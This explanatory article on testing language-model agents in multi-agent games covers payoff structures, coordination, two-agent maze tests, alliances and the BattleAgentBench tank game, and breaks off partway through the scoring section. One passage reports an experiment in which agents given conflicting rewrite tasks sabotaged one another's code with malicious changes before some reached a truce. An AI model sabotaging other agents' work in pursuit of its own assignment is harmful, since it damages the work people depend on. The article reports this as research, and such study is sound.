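# Testing language-model agents in teams: cooperation and rivalry among more than two agents

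## What these tests measure and the ideas they rest on

A multi-agent test of language models puts several models into one game or task and records how they act towards one another. Most tests mark a single model's answer to a question, but the outcome of a multi-agent test depends on every agent's choices. It can therefore show whether a model shares information, keeps an agreement, or leaves a job to a teammate better placed to do it. With more than two agents, a model can cooperate with some agents while competing against others in the same game. In doubles tennis, for example, partners win or lose together, and they can win only if the other pair loses.

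Language models now work in large groups outside of games as well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run at the AI company Anthropic in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Those agents all worked towards one goal, but agents that act for different people also meet over shared resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a current product, a group food order that several people's agents can add to. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that current evaluations largely fail to measure what models can do, or tend to do, in groups.

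### A language model as a player

An agent is a language model that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions or messages in pursuit of a goal. The model alone only turns text into more text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that repeatedly writes the prompt, calls the model, processes the answer and tracks the current state, without a person stepping in.

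*MINDGAMES* (2026), the report on a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, describes how a game between language-model agents runs. A simulator holds the full state of the game, including information hidden from some players. It determines whose turn it is and sends each active player an observation, which is text containing only what that player may know. The player replies in text, and the simulator converts the reply into an action, updates the state and starts the next turn. Players receive a payoff only at the end of the game, typically +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

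A game accepts only certain replies, and a model can lose by giving an invalid one. In the competition's final stage, 339 of 879 games of the word game Codenames ended on an illegal clue. Such a defeat is little evidence of how well agents work as a team. An agent's score also reflects its model and harness together. One team of entrants gave its model an extra layer for memory and deduction, and the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger one, the same design won 45% of the time.

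Messages are actions that affect the game only through what other players do after reading them. The competition's three-player prisoner's dilemma separates messages from other actions. Each round opens with free conversation, and then each player privately decides whether to cooperate or defect with each of its two opponents. Players are free to act against what they said, so a test can also measure how far their choices differ from their words.

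### How payoffs relate

Whether a game is cooperative or competitive depends on how one player's payoff changes with another's. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts games on this basis. In a cooperative setting, the players pursue a shared objective, which can be written as a welfare function that combines all their payoffs, such as a weighted sum. In a competitive setting, their objectives conflict. The extreme case is the two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A mixed-motive setting lies between these. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one where the agents' goals overlap but are not identical.

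For the mixed case Hao and colleagues give a simple formula. Write *sᵢ* for the private payoff of player *i*, and *t* for the payoff its team shares. Then the player's overall payoff is

*uᵢ* = *αᵢ* · *sᵢ* + (1 − *αᵢ*) · *t*

where the weight *αᵢ* lies between 0 and 1. At *α* = 0 only the team's result counts for the player, and at *α* = 1 only its own does.

Suppose a sponsor pays each player in a badminton pair for her own winning shots, and a shuttle drops between the partners. If the front player lunges for it, she can expect 6 for herself and 2 for the team. If she leaves it to her partner, who has the better angle, she gets nothing privately and the team gets 5. If she gives weight *α* to her own payoff and 1 − *α* to the team's, lunging is worth 6*α* + 2(1 − *α*) to her and leaving it is worth 5(1 − *α*). The two are equal at *α* = 1/3, so she leaves the shot when *α* is lower and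 takes it when *α* is higher, although the team then does worse.

Without the sponsor, only the match counts, so *α* is 0 for both partners and their interests coincide. They are still rivals of the other pair, and *t* reflects this because one pair's win is the other pair's defeat. The weight *α* describes relations within a team, and the way *t* depends on the opponents describes relations between teams.

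A tester who uses the formula on language models needs to express the private and team payoffs in a common unit, because doubling the scale of either one changes what a given *α* means. The rules set the payoffs, but they don't determine how an agent will respond to them. A language model typically learns the stakes from its prompt, and it may play as if the weight were quite different from the one in the rules. A tester can estimate the weight in an agent's behaviour by varying the stakes and finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to the other.

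The three-player prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game with no teams. In each pair, both players score well if they both cooperate and poorly if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gains a lot of points at the cooperator's expense. At the end, whoever has the highest total receives +1 and everyone else −1. Three players who cooperate throughout would tie, and all three would win. A player who defects against both others in the last round, while they still cooperate, wins alone. Unlike in a two-player game, two players can also cooperate with each other and defect against the third, and both will finish ahead of it.

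Such a pair is an alliance, meaning temporary cooperation between players whom the rules do not reward together. Either player can end it when it stops being useful. A team is a group of agents whom the rules reward together and who stay together for the whole game, as doubles partners do. Some tests, such as the tank game BattleAgentBench with its seven arrangements, vary the teams themselves. The difference between allies and teammates affects how one reads a log. The rules already reward helping a teammate, but an agent that helps an ally has to judge how long the ally will keep helping back.

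Codenames, with two teams of two, is the closest of the competition's games to doubles, but its partners have fixed, different jobs, which is largely not true in doubles. The spymaster sees which words on the board belong to which team and gives a one-word clue and a number. The operative sees only the board and the words already revealed, and guesses. Spymaster and operative are roles, meaning that the rules give one agent abilities, information, authority or a goal that they do not give the other. A seat is a player's position in the game apart from its role, such as being on the team that starts or, in tennis, having to play into the sun. Testers can swap the models between seats to even out the effect of a lucky position, and between roles to compare their skill at each one, since a model may give excellent clues and guess badly.

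### The stochastic game

Payoffs describe what the players are after. A full description of a game also has to say how it unfolds over time, and the usual tool for this is the stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it by these parts:

- a set of players and a set of states in which the game can be;
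- for each player, a set of actions;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all players together;
- for each player, a reward that depends on the state, on everybody's actions and on the state that follows;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution from which the starting state comes.

In doubles, the state would include the score, who is serving and where everyone is standing. All four players act, and their actions, together with some luck, produce the next state.

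The single-agent counterpart of a stochastic game is the Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in a changing environment. The two differ only in that a stochastic game has a separate action set and reward for each player, so a stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process.

These changes alter what a score means. A decision process has one expected total to maximise, whereas in a stochastic game each player has its own, which depends on how all the others play. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-player example with a discount factor of 0.9, in which the game alternates between two states regardless of what the players do. They play matching pennies in one state and a similar two-by-two game in the other, and whatever one player wins, the other loses. With both players' strategies held fixed, the first player's expected total from the matching-pennies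 state is 6.71. The most that player could guarantee against an opponent who always found the best reply is 4.74. The extra 1.97 comes from this particular opponent's poor play. Reading 6.71 as a measure of the first player's strength would therefore credit it with the opponent's mistakes, and the same applies to a win rate in a game between language models.

The single-agent view is exactly right if all the other players follow fixed rules that depend only on the current state, because the remaining player then faces an ordinary decision process. Keeping a language model's weights fixed during a test is not enough to meet this condition, since its play also depends on the conversation so far. Garrido-Merchán also covers this case. When the other players have memories that the remaining player cannot observe, that player faces a decision process with a hidden part. For an agent in a team,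 the hidden part includes how its partner has interpreted earlier messages.

The textbook definition assumes that all players see the whole state and move at the same time. Games for language models usually relax both assumptions, so *MINDGAMES* adds a separate observation for each player and a rule for whose turn it is. Smith and colleagues also model their scenarios as partially observable games. They leave rewards out of the basic model and score each scenario by the share of players who adopt jointly cooperative strategies.

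### Coordination and cooperation

Two agents can fail as a team because they don't coordinate or because they don't cooperate. Coordination means agreeing on a plan so that their individual choices fit together. Cooperation means being willing to help. A language model counts as willing if it takes the helpful action when it understands the situation and is able to act.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they are certainly willing to cooperate. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two players each choose an option without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the two choices together.

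| | Partner picks 0 | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player picks 0** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Player picks 1** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Player picks 2** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A single agent choosing for both players would take the 10. For a player who has no idea what the partner will do and treats the partner's three options as equally likely, option 0 is worth (10 − 20 + 0)/3 = −3.33 on average, option 1 is worth −4.67, and option 2 is worth 1.33, so option 2 is the cautious choice. Two simple learning programs that start from such estimates settle on option 2 and collect 4 each round. They lose 6 points a round because they have no common plan, even though their payoffs are identical and neither has any reason to hold back. Language models can agree on a plan if the game allows messages, so a result from a silent game may not carry over to one with conversation.

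Agents can fail to cooperate even when the task requires no difficult planning. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents could help others without losing anything themselves. Some models disregarded the group's outcome even when explicitly told to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes cooperated less. The experiments also separated competence from cooperation. Models that understood the task but did not help responded to very small incentives, while models that had trouble carrying out the task did better with explicit protocols. This is fairly good evidence that the two faults are separate, since a bonus for helping should do little for an agent that was already trying to help.

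In practice the boundary is less clear. *CooperBench* (2026), which tests coding agents as teammates, traces their failures to problems with communication, commitment and expectation. Agents do not pass on key information, do not follow through on promises, and do not work out what their partners are doing. A wrong expectation is plainly a problem of coordination, but a broken promise is harder to classify. The agent may have dropped the promise for something it ranked higher or lost track of it, and the record of its actions can look the same either way. *CooperBench* counts all three as gaps in capability. The Concordia scenarios of Smith and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. They reward agents for finding and achieving mutual gains, so an agent can score badly because it is unwilling to cooperate or because it misses the opportunity.

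Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show the distinction in software work. In one, groups of agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together, so they shared a goal. Agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed many changes to the shared code, but the changes often conflicted and few were accepted. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. These agents had mostly avoided the need to coordinate, so their acceptance rate alone doesn't show that they coordinated well.

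The other experiment gave the agents conflicting aims. Three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model that Anthropic tested, the agents soon began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. No plan could have satisfied all three orders, so peace required at least some of the agents to give up their task. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to intervene, which also meant leaving their own assignments unfinished.

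## What a test with two agents can and cannot show

In a two-agent test, exactly two agents interact, as partners, rivals or both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BattleAgentBench*, criticized research on language models for relying too heavily on such tests. They wrote that few studies looked at cooperation and competition together, and that even those few kept to "two-agent interaction with unevenly distributed responsibilities". They gave badminton doubles as an example of a neglected case.

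### How far the complaint holds

Surveys of the field list many tests but often leave out how many agents play. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes eight multi-agent benchmarks in a table with a column for the type of agent but none for the number. The number can be found from the games themselves. These five tests date from 2023 and 2024, and each appears in that survey or in *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026).

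| Test | What the agents do | Agents in a game | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Coordination (its Overcooked game) | Cook dishes together | 2 | Equal |
| GTBench | Play classic games such as Connect-4 | 2 | Equal apart from turn order |
| Sotopia | Act out social situations | 2 | Different characters with private goals |
| GovSim | Share a fishery or pasture without exhausting it | 5 | Equal |
| AvalonBench | Complete or sabotage missions for one of two sides | 5 | Unequal and secret |

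Avalon is a counterexample to the complaint as Wang and colleagues worded it, since its five players cooperate with their own side and compete against the other. Wang and colleagues themselves cite AvalonBench, and they describe MindAgent, a test of cooperation, as covering two or more agents. MineLand, which is set in the video game Minecraft, supports 64. The complaint about unequal responsibility doesn't fit the two-agent tests in the table well, because the cooks in standard Overcooked have the same abilities.

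A narrower version of the complaint is still correct. None of the five tests has two openly declared teams of equals, as doubles does, and Wang and colleagues added that arrangement. In Avalon, two of the five players start without knowing who is on their side, so much of the game consists of finding out.

Testers have since moved further beyond pairs. The NeurIPS 2025 competition included a three-player prisoner's dilemma and Codenames with two teams of two. In the contest that Smith and colleagues report, agents first earned an Elo rating, as used in chess, in scenarios that were new to them. The top five then met in cross-play, games that combine different models or agents, to determine the winner. But two-agent tests remain common. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) ran one on 32 models in *The Collaboration Gap*, and the prompts in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) still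 refer to a single "other agent".

Zhu and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint about inequality. They class all eight of their benchmarks as homogeneous and object that teams of specialists and teams with a manager are missing. The two complaints are compatible, because one concerns the agents and the other concerns the jobs the rules give them. Two copies of the same model are homogeneous even if one gives orders and the other carries them out.

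Cooperative settings that include competition are still scarce in 2026. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve frameworks for building teams of agents and classes eleven as cooperative, one as competitive and none as both. Only one of them, CAMEL, is fixed at two agents. These frameworks are tools for getting work done, not tests, but the comparison suggests that the number of agents is now less of a limitation than the lack of mixed motives.

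### Why two became the default

Cost is one reason to test only two agents. Each time an agent speaks, it has to read the whole conversation so far, so later turns cost more. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an agent reads an average of *K*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, where *K* is the number of tokens in each message and *T* is the number of turns. With 200-token messages and 50 turns, that is 4,900 tokens per turn and 245,000 for the game. If four agents each speak as often as the two did, the game takes 100 turns and the total rises to 990,000 tokens, about four times as many.

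The number of possible games grows even faster. A set of 32 models contains 496 pairs, but those models can be assigned to four distinct seats in 1,048,576 ways. Davidson and colleagues found that even the pairs were too many to test, so they tested only a selection.

Failures are also easier to trace in a pair. Wang and colleagues included two-agent stages in their benchmark because two is the smallest number that allows cooperation or competition, which minimizes the effect of group size. In a larger group, a mistake can pass through several agents before it does any damage. Qi and colleagues define failure attribution as identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step, and they point out that long chains of interaction obscure both. Suppose one agent misreads a figure, a second repeats the error in a summary, and a third acts on the summary. The third agent's action is the visible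 failure, although that agent may have done its job well.

Two-agent tests are also attractive because game theory provides a standard of good play for some two-player games. In a two-player zero-sum game, that standard is the amount a player could guarantee itself against any opponent, such as the 4.74 in Garrido-Merchán's matching-pennies example.

Finally, developers train chat models for a conversation between two parties, a user who asks and an assistant who helps. CAMEL applied this pattern to agents. As Hao and colleagues describe it, one model plays the user and another the assistant, and the two work through a task together. The programming interfaces for chat models also typically have separate places for standing instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies, but none for another agent.

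This affects results even when only two agents play. If a tester passes one agent's messages to the other as user messages, the receiving model may become too agreeable, because it was trained to please users. Davidson and colleagues therefore told each model that the user would only relay messages, and they began every message with a label showing whether it came from the user or the other agent. Similar labels could identify a third or fourth speaker, so larger groups are possible with this interface, though awkward.

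### An unequal pair in a kitchen

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the kind of pair that Wang and colleagues had complained about. Each of the two cooks can use equipment that the other cannot reach, and only one knows the recipe. To make a dish, the cook with the recipe has to explain what it needs, and the other has to prepare it and pass it across. The cooks coordinate in ordinary language.

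A finished dish is good evidence that the two agents cooperated, since neither could have made it alone. An unfinished dish is harder to interpret, so Sun and colleagues also measure how far the agents got, how well each initiates cooperation and how well each responds. Suppose a soup fails for lack of chopped onion. The first agent may never have asked for onion, which is a failure to initiate, or it may have asked and the second agent fetched a plate instead, which is a failure to respond.

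Forcing the agents to cooperate is a weakness of the design. Davidson and colleagues object that when only a team can complete a task, a tester cannot separate a model's skill at the task from its skill at working with others. If a team fails to prepare a meal, for example, the model may be bad at cooking or bad at working with its partner.

When two agents have different roles, like the spymaster and the operative in Codenames, a tester has to swap the roles to learn how good a model is at each. The rules also fix who leads, which equal partners must work out for themselves.

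### A maze for two

The maze test of Davidson and colleagues avoids these problems and is the best argument for testing agents in pairs. The main experiments use mazes of six by six cells, in which 30% of the cells are walls and the shortest route takes seven to nine steps on average. Each agent receives a copy of the maze with a random half of the cells hidden, and the two copies together show every cell. The agents then talk for up to 50 turns and may move only one step at a time, after both have agreed.

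The agents can communicate however they like, except for the phrase that marks the end of the game. This makes their conversations hard to parse with ordinary code, so another language model extracts the agreed route and a program checks it against the real maze. The program tries many coordinate systems and uses the one most favourable to the pair, so that agents aren't penalised for numbering the cells from an unusual corner.

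For comparison, each model also solves mazes alone, under two conditions. In one, it sees the complete maze. In the other, it must combine both incomplete copies, acting as a single-agent coordinator (one agent that does the whole team's work with all the team's information). A model that fails in this second condition has trouble with divided information even without a partner. If it succeeds there but fails in a pair, the trouble comes from working together.

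The main score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the agents' remaining distance to the goal when they stop. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75, and a pair that ends further from the goal than it began scores below zero.

About half of the 32 models were nearly perfect when working alone with the full maze. Dividing the information between two maps made about a third of the models perform significantly worse. In self-play, where every agent is a copy of the same model, almost all of the models did worse than they did alone. GPT-4.1-mini could solve the mazes alone, but two copies of it scored 0.39 on average and reached the goal in only 1% of games.

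GPT-5 was an exception to this drop. Two copies of it scored 0.99 and succeeded in 97% of games, and their few recorded failures came from the program that reads the routes. Mazes of this size were therefore too easy to test the best model of 2025. Testers can make the mazes larger, but GPT-5 did almost as well in ten-by-ten mazes.

Some of the drop in weaker models may also come from the procedure. An agent working alone writes out its whole route and can then revise it, while a pair has to agree on every step. Davidson and colleagues found it unlikely that the limits on turns and text length explained the result, but a single agent that had to confirm each move separately would have been a closer comparison.

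Pairs of different models produced the most interesting results. Here are the average scores for four pairs of a stronger and a weaker model, along with each model's average score when paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger and weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Two copies of the weaker | Mixed pair, stronger starts | Mixed pair, weaker starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
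| Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

In all four cases the mixed pair did worse than two copies of the stronger model, even though the stronger agent could veto every bad move. In the first two rows, who spoke first also mattered a great deal. The differences in the last two rows are within the margin of error.

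The transcripts suggest why the opening matters. When o3 began, it laid out a coordinate system, described its half of the map and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini began, it explained little beyond the symbols, and o3 partly copied its style and planned only a few steps ahead. A poor start can also leave two agents picturing the same maze differently. In a game between two copies of Grok-3, one agent wrote coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. The misunderstanding was not obvious at first because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order.

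Davidson and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing agents in the middle of a game. They let o3 open a conversation with a weak model and then put a second copy of the weak model in o3's place. A single opening message from o3 raised the score substantially, though the message could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the maze. Bringing o3 into a game that two weak agents had started helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer they had talked without it.

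With only two agents, a tester can change one model, one message or the order of speaking and see what difference it makes. The tester can make the same changes in a group of eight, but the other six agents will also react, which makes the direct effect hard to isolate.

The result still applies only to the kind of task tested. In the LLM-Coordination experiments that van Duijn and colleagues review, language models without special training matched or beat purpose-trained programs at Overcooked. At Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, most of them barely scored, while the trained programs were nearly perfect. A tester who used only one of these games would have misjudged how well the models cooperate in general.

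### What needs a third player

Each agent in the maze has one possible partner and no opponent, so several kinds of behaviour cannot occur, however well a tester designs the task.

An agent with only one possible partner can work with it or refuse, but it cannot choose a better partner. In the maze tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.61 when it opened a game with its relative Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.36 when it opened one with GPT-4.1. Davidson and colleagues see signs of an affinity within model families, though Flash was also the better maze partner in general, judging by its games with its own copy. Testing whether Flash-Lite would pick Flash over GPT-4.1 if both were available requires at least three agents.

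The same applies to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which examines whether signs of similarity can make agents cooperate. In one version, each agent learns how similar its partner's decision-making is to its own, as a percentage based on both agents' answers to a benchmark. With two agents, a higher percentage can only make an agent more or less willing to cooperate. If there were a third agent, it could also lead the two similar agents to favour each other at the third one's expense.

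Agents can form an alliance against another agent only in a game with at least three. In a two-player zero-sum game, no agreement can benefit both sides. With three players, two can gain at the expense of the third, even though the payoffs still add up to zero. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies the difficulty this creates. Suppose that in a three-player game, Ann and Ben can each choose whether to help the other, and Cem's moves don't affect the result.

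| | Ben helps | Ben does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps** | Ann 1, Ben 1, Cem −2 | Ann −1, Ben 2, Cem −1 |
| **Ann does not help** | Ann 2, Ben −1, Cem −1 | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cem 0 |

Every cell adds up to zero, so the game as a whole is pure competition. But Ann and Ben face a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by not helping, whatever the other does. The 2020 paper found that dilemmas of this kind arise often in randomly generated games. Simple learning programs, which adjust their play step by step to raise their own payoff, failed to reach reasonable outcomes in these dilemmas. Testing whether language models can keep an alliance together under competition requires a game with this structure, which no two-player zero-sum game has.

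An agent may also have more to gain from betraying its partner when another ally is available. In a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects loses the partner's future goodwill and has nobody to replace it. A third player can make an offer that more than covers the loss. An agent that cooperates in the two-player game may do so only because it has no other possible ally, so its loyalty there is weak evidence of how it will act when it gets a better offer.

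Free riding, which means benefiting from a joint effort without contributing, is easy to detect in a pair. If Ann has put 10 coins into a common pot and finds 15 in it, Ben put in 5. If Ann, Ben and Cem share the pot, and Ann has put in 10 and finds 20, the other two may have given 5 each, or one may have given all 10. Ann does not know whom to blame, and if she contributes less in response, she may also punish a player who was generous. The tester can look up who paid what, but when the work consists of ideas and checks instead of coins, even a full log may not be enough to tell who contributed most.

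Finally, two players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other for past treatment, but no third player is watching. If Cem watches Ann play with Ben, how she treats Ben can affect whether Cem trusts her. She may then keep a promise to Ben even if she loses more by it than he could ever give back, so that Cem will be her partner later. To find out whether an agent does this, a tester can compare games in which Cem sees the exchange with games in which he does not.

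### How quickly the possibilities multiply

The number of ways to divide *n* agents into groups grows much faster than the number of pairs, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Two agents can only be together or apart. Four agents can be divided in 15 ways: one group of four (1 way), a group of three and one agent alone (4 ways), two pairs (3 ways), one pair and two agents alone (6 ways), or all four alone (1 way).

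| Agents | Possible pairs | Possible groupings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 8 | 28 | 4,140 |

The last column counts each agent as distinct, which is right when the agents run on different models. If all eight agents are copies of one model and their seats are equivalent, only the sizes of the groups matter, and the 4,140 groupings reduce to 22. A tester can also fix the teams in advance. There are 105 ways to divide eight agents into four pairs, but only 3 ways to divide four agents into two pairs.

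Alliances don't always fit these groupings. Ann may have an agreement with Ben, and Ben with Cem, while Ann and Cem are enemies. If each pair can be allied or not, independently of the others, there are 2 possible patterns of alliance for two agents, 64 for four and more than 268 million for eight. A two-agent test can cover both of its patterns, but no test can cover all those for eight agents, so a result from a game that large comes from a small sample of the situations that could have arisen.

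### A prize that three players cannot settle

More agents also bring a difficulty that doesn't arise between two, as the three-player majority game shows. In this game, three players can share a prize of 1, and any two of them can decide how to divide it.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree to take 0.5 each, which leaves Cem with nothing. Cem can offer Ben 0.6 and keep 0.4, and both gain. Now Ann has nothing, so she offers Cem 0.5 and keeps 0.5, and again both gain. Ben is now left out and can make an offer of his own, so the bargaining can go on forever.

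No cleverer division would end it. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the shares of Ann, Ben and Cem. Any pair can take the whole prize, so a pair that receives less than 1 has a reason to break away. A stable division therefore has to satisfy three conditions:

- *a* + *b* ≥ 1
- *a* + *c* ≥ 1
- *b* + *c* ≥ 1

Each share appears twice in this list, so adding the conditions gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 3. The shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide. Even equal thirds are unstable, because any two players together hold 2/3 and could get 1.

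With only two players, who must agree before either gets anything, neither can do better by leaving once they have settled on a way to divide the whole prize. If Ann gets 0.7 and Ben gets 0.3, Ben may think it unfair, but he gets nothing by walking away and has nobody else to bargain with. The same holds for every other division of the whole prize, although the two may quarrel about which one to choose.

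Real games do end, because a deadline stops the offers, binding agreements keep players from leaving, or a language model may reject any split except equal thirds as unfair. The arithmetic shows only that the payoffs do not determine the result. The order of offers and the last moment for changing sides may therefore decide who wins, so a report that omits them leaves out an important part of the experiment.

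A player's score in such a game can also be a poor measure of its skill. When two players share the prize, the third gets nothing, however well it negotiated. If three copies of one model play and always divide the whole prize, their average share is 1/3 whether the model bargains well or badly. To judge its skill from the shares, a tester has to mix it with other models and vary the seats over many games.

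### Why the guarantees of two-player games fail

The best-known guarantee in game theory applies to two-player zero-sum games. Hao and colleagues state it as an equation, in which *U*₁ is the first player's expected payoff and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies:

max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of *U*₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of *U*₁(σ₁, σ₂)

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee itself, whatever the opponent does. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold the first player. The two sides are equal, and this number is called the value of the game. Strategies may include random choices, such as picking each option in rock-paper-scissors a third of the time.

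It follows that each player has a safe strategy that guarantees it at least its side of the game's value against any opponent. A player also gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. If two players have prepared for different equilibria, their strategies still form an equilibrium when they meet.

None of this holds in a small variant of the majority game. Ann, Ben and Cem each secretly name one of the other two. If two players name each other, they each win 1/6 and the third loses 1/3. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. The payoffs always add up to zero.

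If Ann and Ben name each other, neither gains by switching alone, and Cem cannot change the outcome, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true of Ann with Cem and of Ben with Cem. Ann gets 1/6 in two of these equilibria and −1/3 in the third, so the game has no single value for her. No strategy guarantees her more than −1/3, because she loses 1/3 whatever she does if Ben and Cem name each other.

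With three players, strategies from different equilibria may also fail to form an equilibrium when combined. Suppose Ann names Ben because she expects an alliance with him, Ben names Cem, and Cem names Ann. Each strategy belongs to some equilibrium, but no two players have named each other, so all three get 0. Ann would have done better to name Cem. In a two-player zero-sum game, she could have played safe without predicting her opponent's move, but here she has to predict which alliance will form.

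An equilibrium still exists when three players compete, but it no longer comes with the guarantee. Two players whose interests partly coincide don't have the guarantee either, as the coordination game with payoffs of 10, 6 and 4 showed. A tester who moves from two rivals to three can no longer measure each model against one fixed standard of safe play. A model that loses to an alliance of the other two may have played as well as anyone could, or it may have missed an earlier chance to join one of them. The final score is the same in both cases, so the tester has to look at the players' earlier offers to tell which happened.

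## A worked case: one tank game with seven team arrangements

BattleAgentBench uses one game to test single agents, pairs and larger groups, so it is a good example of how changing the teams changes a test. Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University published it in August 2024 with results for 11 language models. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are now useful mainly as a record of what such a test measures.

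### The tanks and the messages

In BattleAgentBench, language models drive the tanks in a version of Battle City, an old Nintendo game in which tanks shoot their way through brick walls to reach a base. Wang and colleagues adapted it from *battle-city-ai*, a free copy of the original by the programmer firemark in which small programs drive the tanks.

The map is 512 by 512 units, and each tank or base is 32 by 32. On each turn, a model can move its tank up, down, left or right, or shoot straight ahead. A shot can remove a piece of wall or damage a tank. The agents' tanks have a health of 5. Most stages also contain ten neutral tanks, which move and shoot at random and have a health of 1.

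Every tank has its own agent, so two tanks on the same side can fail to work together. In earlier tests that used the strategy game StarCraft II, one model commanded all the units on its side. Wang and colleagues point out that a match between two such armies is really a game between two players, however many units are on the field.

In the stages with partners, each turn the agent receives, as text, the position, direction and health of its own tank, its teammate and the enemy tanks. The text also gives the positions of the bases and nearby walls, and lists the enemies the team attacked in the last round. The prompt has the model choose a target, plan its attack, plan its cooperation and then give its commands, in that order. It also includes tactical advice, such as shooting immediately when an enemy tank blocks the way and not changing targets too often. Some of the sensible play in the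 logs may therefore come from the prompt.

For cooperation, the agent has four options each turn:

- send a request, in ordinary language, to a tank it names;
- keep the current cooperation going;
- end it;
- do without cooperation.

The agent makes this choice in addition to its move, so sending a message doesn't use up its turn. The agent that receives a request can accept or reject it.

Messages can add less here than in the maze test of Davidson and colleagues, where each agent saw only half of the map. The tank drivers can all see where everyone is, so they can tell each other little except what they intend to do next, and the list of recent targets already shows some of that. Wang and colleagues want to add hidden information later.

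### The seven stages

Stages 1 and 2 last 60 turns and the others last 80. The ten neutral tanks appear from stage 2 onwards.

| Stage | Agents | Teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Reach a base |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Reach a base while neutral tanks move about |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Destroy an enemy base and protect one's own |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Destroy the rival's base and protect one's own |
| 5 | 4 | 2 teams of two | The same, against another pair |
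| 6 | 4 | 4 single players | Defeat the other three, with alliances allowed |
| 7 | 8 or 6 | 4 or 3 teams of two | Defeat all other pairs, with alliances allowed |

Stage 5 uses the team arrangement of badminton doubles, which Wang and colleagues found missing from earlier tests, and only partners can cooperate. In stage 6, no agent has a permanent partner, but an agent can form an alliance with one other. Stage 7 combines the two, so an agent has a teammate and can also form an alliance with an agent from another team.

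Stage 3 is easier than its description suggests. The two partners have a base to protect, but no other agents are in the game, so the only possible attackers are neutral tanks that wander and fire at random.

Wang and colleagues describe stage 7 as having eight agents in four teams, but their table of settings lists six agents in three teams. This affects how to interpret the scores, because a pair would have six rival tanks to shoot at in the first case and only four in the second. The one transcript they print from this stage is slight evidence for six agents. In it, tank 3 refers to tank 0 as its teammate, which would make sense if the server assigned six tanks to three teams in turn (0 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 5). This is a guess, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code.

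The first two stages involve no cooperation. Wang and colleagues included them to separate poor driving from poor teamwork, which are hard to tell apart in the shared kitchen of *Collab-Overcooked*. If an agent cannot reach a base on an almost empty map, its failure in a team is weak evidence that it cooperates badly. Wang and colleagues say the early stages separate driving from teamwork "to some extent", which is fair because these stages test whether a model can find its way, but not how well it would attack a base, guard one or choose targets on its own.

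### How the scoring works

In stages 1 and 2, the main measure is forward distance, which is how much closer to the base the tank is at the end than at the start:

forward distance = *d*(start, base) − *d*(end, base)

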